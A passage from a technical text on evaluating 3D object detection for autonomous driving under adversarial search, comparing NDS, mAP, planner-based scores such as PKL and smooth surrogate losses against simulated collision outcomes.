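The five errors e concern position, size, direction, speed and other attributes of the detected objects. Unlike the mAP described earlier, this one matches objects by the distance between their centres on the ground. The search produced these failures in the CARLA simulator, using two planners:

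| Manoeuvre | Missed detections | Mean position error | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 148 of 475 | 6 cm | 0.81 |
| Following a vehicle that overtakes | 67 of 682 | Under 1 cm | 0.94 |
| Overtaking | 22 of 728 | 10 cm | 0.96 |
| Right turn | 27 of 627 | 2 cm | 0.97 |
| Left turn | 1 of 390 | 6 cm | 0.98 |

In the left turn, a mean position error of 6 cm lowers the NDS by only 0.006. The tracker deletes a vehicle only after a second without a detection, so it would normally keep tracking the vehicle after a single miss. In some attacks, a run of position errors gradually moved the tracked position away from the vehicle's true position. The NDS does not depend on the order of errors, so a steady drift gets the same score as errors that cancel out.

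Sadeghi and colleagues also designed a score that penalises long gaps. It averages NDS with 1 minus the longest gap, measured as a share of the vehicle's track. When the search optimised this score for the vehicle-following manoeuvre, missed detections fell from 148 to 63, but the mean position error grew from 6 to 55 cm. Penalising long gaps had shifted the search towards position errors, and the planner still failed.

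These failures may be rare in ordinary driving. When Sadeghi and colleagues added random changes to the error sequences, most collisions soon disappeared while the perception scores stayed high. They had also adjusted the system until 100 random samples of typical detector errors caused no collision in any scenario. That is weaker evidence than 100 collision-free runs on a finished system, because they chose the settings to avoid collisions on those samples.

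The rarity of these failures offers less protection against someone who searches for them. But an attacker would still have to find a patch or image perturbation that makes a real detector produce the right errors at the right moments, and the study did not test this. The study also involved only cars, and the other vehicles followed fixed paths, but it does show that a high NDS cannot rule out a collision.

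### Scores that use a planner

One remedy is to weigh perception errors by their effect on the planned path. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed the *planning KL-divergence* (PKL). They trained a neural planner to predict where a car will be at several moments over the next four seconds. For each scene, the planner receives the true objects and then the detected ones, and PKL measures how much its predictions differ:

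$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\Delta \,\|\, Q_\Delta\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

P is the distribution of positions predicted from the true objects, Q is the one predicted from the detections, and Δ is the time ahead. A simplified planner that only chooses between continuing and stopping shows how this works:

| Objects given to the planner | Continue | Stop | Divergence |
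|---|---|---|---|
| True objects | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| False car on the pavement | 89% | 11% | 0.0005 |
| False car in the lane | 10% | 90% | 1.76 |

Both false cars could lower mAP by the same amount. In a survey, people judged which errors were more dangerous in 75 scenes where PKL and NDS disagreed, and they agreed with PKL 79% of the time. However, some comments suggested that participants had misunderstood the task, and the survey measured opinions about danger rather than how a car actually drove.

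PKL can distinguish situations that have the same mAP. In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), one detector had an mAP of 0.49 both when the car was standing still and when it was moving slowly. Its PKL was 0.13 when the car was still and 1.24 when it was moving slowly, where an error can affect the next movement. But the planner is not given the car's route, so at a junction it may be uncertain whether to turn left or right for reasons unrelated to perception.

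A large PKL also doesn't always mean harm, because a needless stop can change the plan as much as a missed pedestrian. PKL can also understate a problem. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) describes scenes in which false objects sharply raised the planner's internal costs but barely changed PKL. If the car keeps the same path, the low PKL is correct for that frame, but one more error might change the car's decision. The paper's alternative score uses the change in cost, so it can flag such cases earlier, but it also gives a high score to some errors that never affect the car.

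All these scores depend on the planner. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) fed the same objects to two planners in closed-loop tests. With perfect information about the visible objects, one succeeded in 89.7% of events and the other in 56.8%. Adapting the detectors to each vehicle's sensors helped the better planner with all three detectors tested, but helped the other with only two. An evaluator should therefore use the planner from the vehicle under test, or check whether several planners produce the same ranking.

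Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, checked whether planner-based scores actually predict driving better. They ran 16 lidar detectors on 36 simulated routes with one planner. They did not test PKL, but measured the distance between the paths planned from true and detected objects. The correlations, without their signs, were:

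| Score | With driving score | With number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| mAP | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average distance between planned paths | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Distance between the paths' end points | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The planner-based scores did worse, which is a good reason not to rely on them alone. But the order of the top scores is uncertain, because with 16 detectors a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval from about 0.62 to 0.95. None of the tests involved an attack, and the 16 detectors included a half-trained and a fully trained version of each design, a difference in quality large enough to make any reasonable score look good.

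### Weighting errors without a planner

Simple geometry can capture some of the danger without favouring one planner. The planning-aware precision in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) leaves out hidden objects. It also rejects a detection that places an object's nearest surface too far behind the real one, because the car would brake late.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*. Their score rewards boxes that cover the whole object as seen from the car and do not place it too far away. The average of this score and NDS had a correlation of 0.93 with collision rates in an earlier closed-loop study, compared with 0.81 for NDS alone and 0.70 for mAP. A detector could still do well on the geometric score by drawing boxes that are too large and too close, which would make the car brake unnecessarily, but including NDS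 in the average discourages this.

Liao and colleagues also trained an end-to-end driving model to focus more on the near side of each object. Its NDS fell from 52.4% to 51.5%, while the collision rate of its planned paths on recorded drives fell from 0.111% to 0.078%. A developer who selected models by NDS would have rejected the version with fewer collisions. These collision rates are also surrogates, because the recorded traffic could not react.

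### Smooth substitutes for mAP

Attack software often cannot optimise mAP directly. Moving a predicted box by a few centimetres usually leaves mAP unchanged, so the result doesn't show which direction to search. mAP jumps when the box crosses the matching threshold.

In their search for the most damaging blur, colour shift and image shift, Wang and colleagues replaced mAP with a sum of distances. For each real object v, the software finds the distance d to the nearest predicted box of the same class and caps it at the matching threshold τ:

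$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_v \min(d_v, \tau)$$

The sum changes smoothly as long as the boxes stay within the threshold. The cap stops the search from gaining anything by pushing a lost box even farther away. But the sum can still favour the wrong attack. Suppose τ is 2 metres and the scene contains three cars:

| | Distances to nearest boxes | Sum | Cars still matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 m | 1.5 | 3 |
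| Attack R | 1.9, 1.9, 1.9 m | 5.7 | 3 |
| Attack S | 0.5, 0.5, over 2 m | 3.0 | 2 |

The search would rank R above S, even though only S makes a car disappear. R may still be harmful, since an error of 1.9 metres could put a car in the wrong lane.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the sum generally rose as matches fell, so it is a sensible guide for a search, but there were exceptions. For one detector, random settings for scaling and shifting the image gave a sum of 41.6 and left 19.6 objects matched on average. A fixed setting at maximum strength raised the sum to 51.4 but left 21.4 objects matched. Ranking attacks by the sum would put these two in the wrong order. An evaluator could avoid this by keeping several of the best candidates from the search and comparing their matches.

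### Why evaluators still need surrogates

Scores calculated from recorded data have the advantage of speed. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to calculate them for a detector, and three days to drive it through the simulated routes. Three days per result is too slow for an attack that tries thousands of perturbations.

The slower test does not measure real harm either. Philion and colleagues note that simulators give biased estimates of driving on real roads, while real drives are expensive and impossible to repeat exactly. E2E-LD is also a surrogate. It covers one second of driving on warped images, and its averages under attack, between 0.38 and 0.72 metres, do not show whether the car would later have left its lane or recovered.

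This is a good argument for using surrogates to search for attacks and discard weak ones, but not for judging an attack by the same score used to find it. Simulators have their own errors, but most differ from those of mAP or lane accuracy, so an attack that looks dangerous in both kinds of test is a better candidate for a trial on a closed track.

### Checking a surrogate

As with any success condition, the evaluator should fix the surrogate and its threshold before the main test. If the threshold or another setting has to be chosen from data, the evaluator should use a separate set of clips. Sato and Chen instead chose the number of steps in PSLD on the same 100 clips they used to report its correlation.

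The next step is to optimise one score and report another that fails in different ways. Reporting attack success rate after optimising mAP adds little, because badly drawn boxes affect both. Sato and Chen's lane attack is a better example, since the search shifted the average position of the detected lines and the evaluation measured how the car moved. Developers can follow the same rule by keeping some attacks and at least one score out of training.

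The evaluator then has to compare the surrogate with driving outcomes under attack, separately for each kind of attack. The number of clips limits what this comparison can establish. If the measured correlation is 0.5, the 95% interval is:

| Attacked clips | Range for the true correlation |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 |

The clips should cover the whole range of the surrogate. If only high-scoring attacks go into the simulator, the evaluator will never find those that score poorly but cause a crash. In an invented test, an evaluator ranks 1,000 attacked clips by their loss of mAP and simulates 25 from each quarter:

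| Loss of mAP | Clips simulated | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 25 | 6 |
| Second quarter | 25 | 5 |
| Third quarter | 25 | 1 |
| Lowest quarter | 25 | 7 |

Someone then has to look at the images. In the quarter with the highest mAP loss, most of the 19 clips without a collision contain false boxes on the pavement, so mAP loss is a poor measure of danger there. In all seven collisions in the lowest quarter, the attack removed the box for the only pedestrian in the car's lane and left about twenty other boxes untouched, so mAP hardly changed. The evaluator can now add a score for pedestrians in the car's path and test it on clips that were not used to design it.
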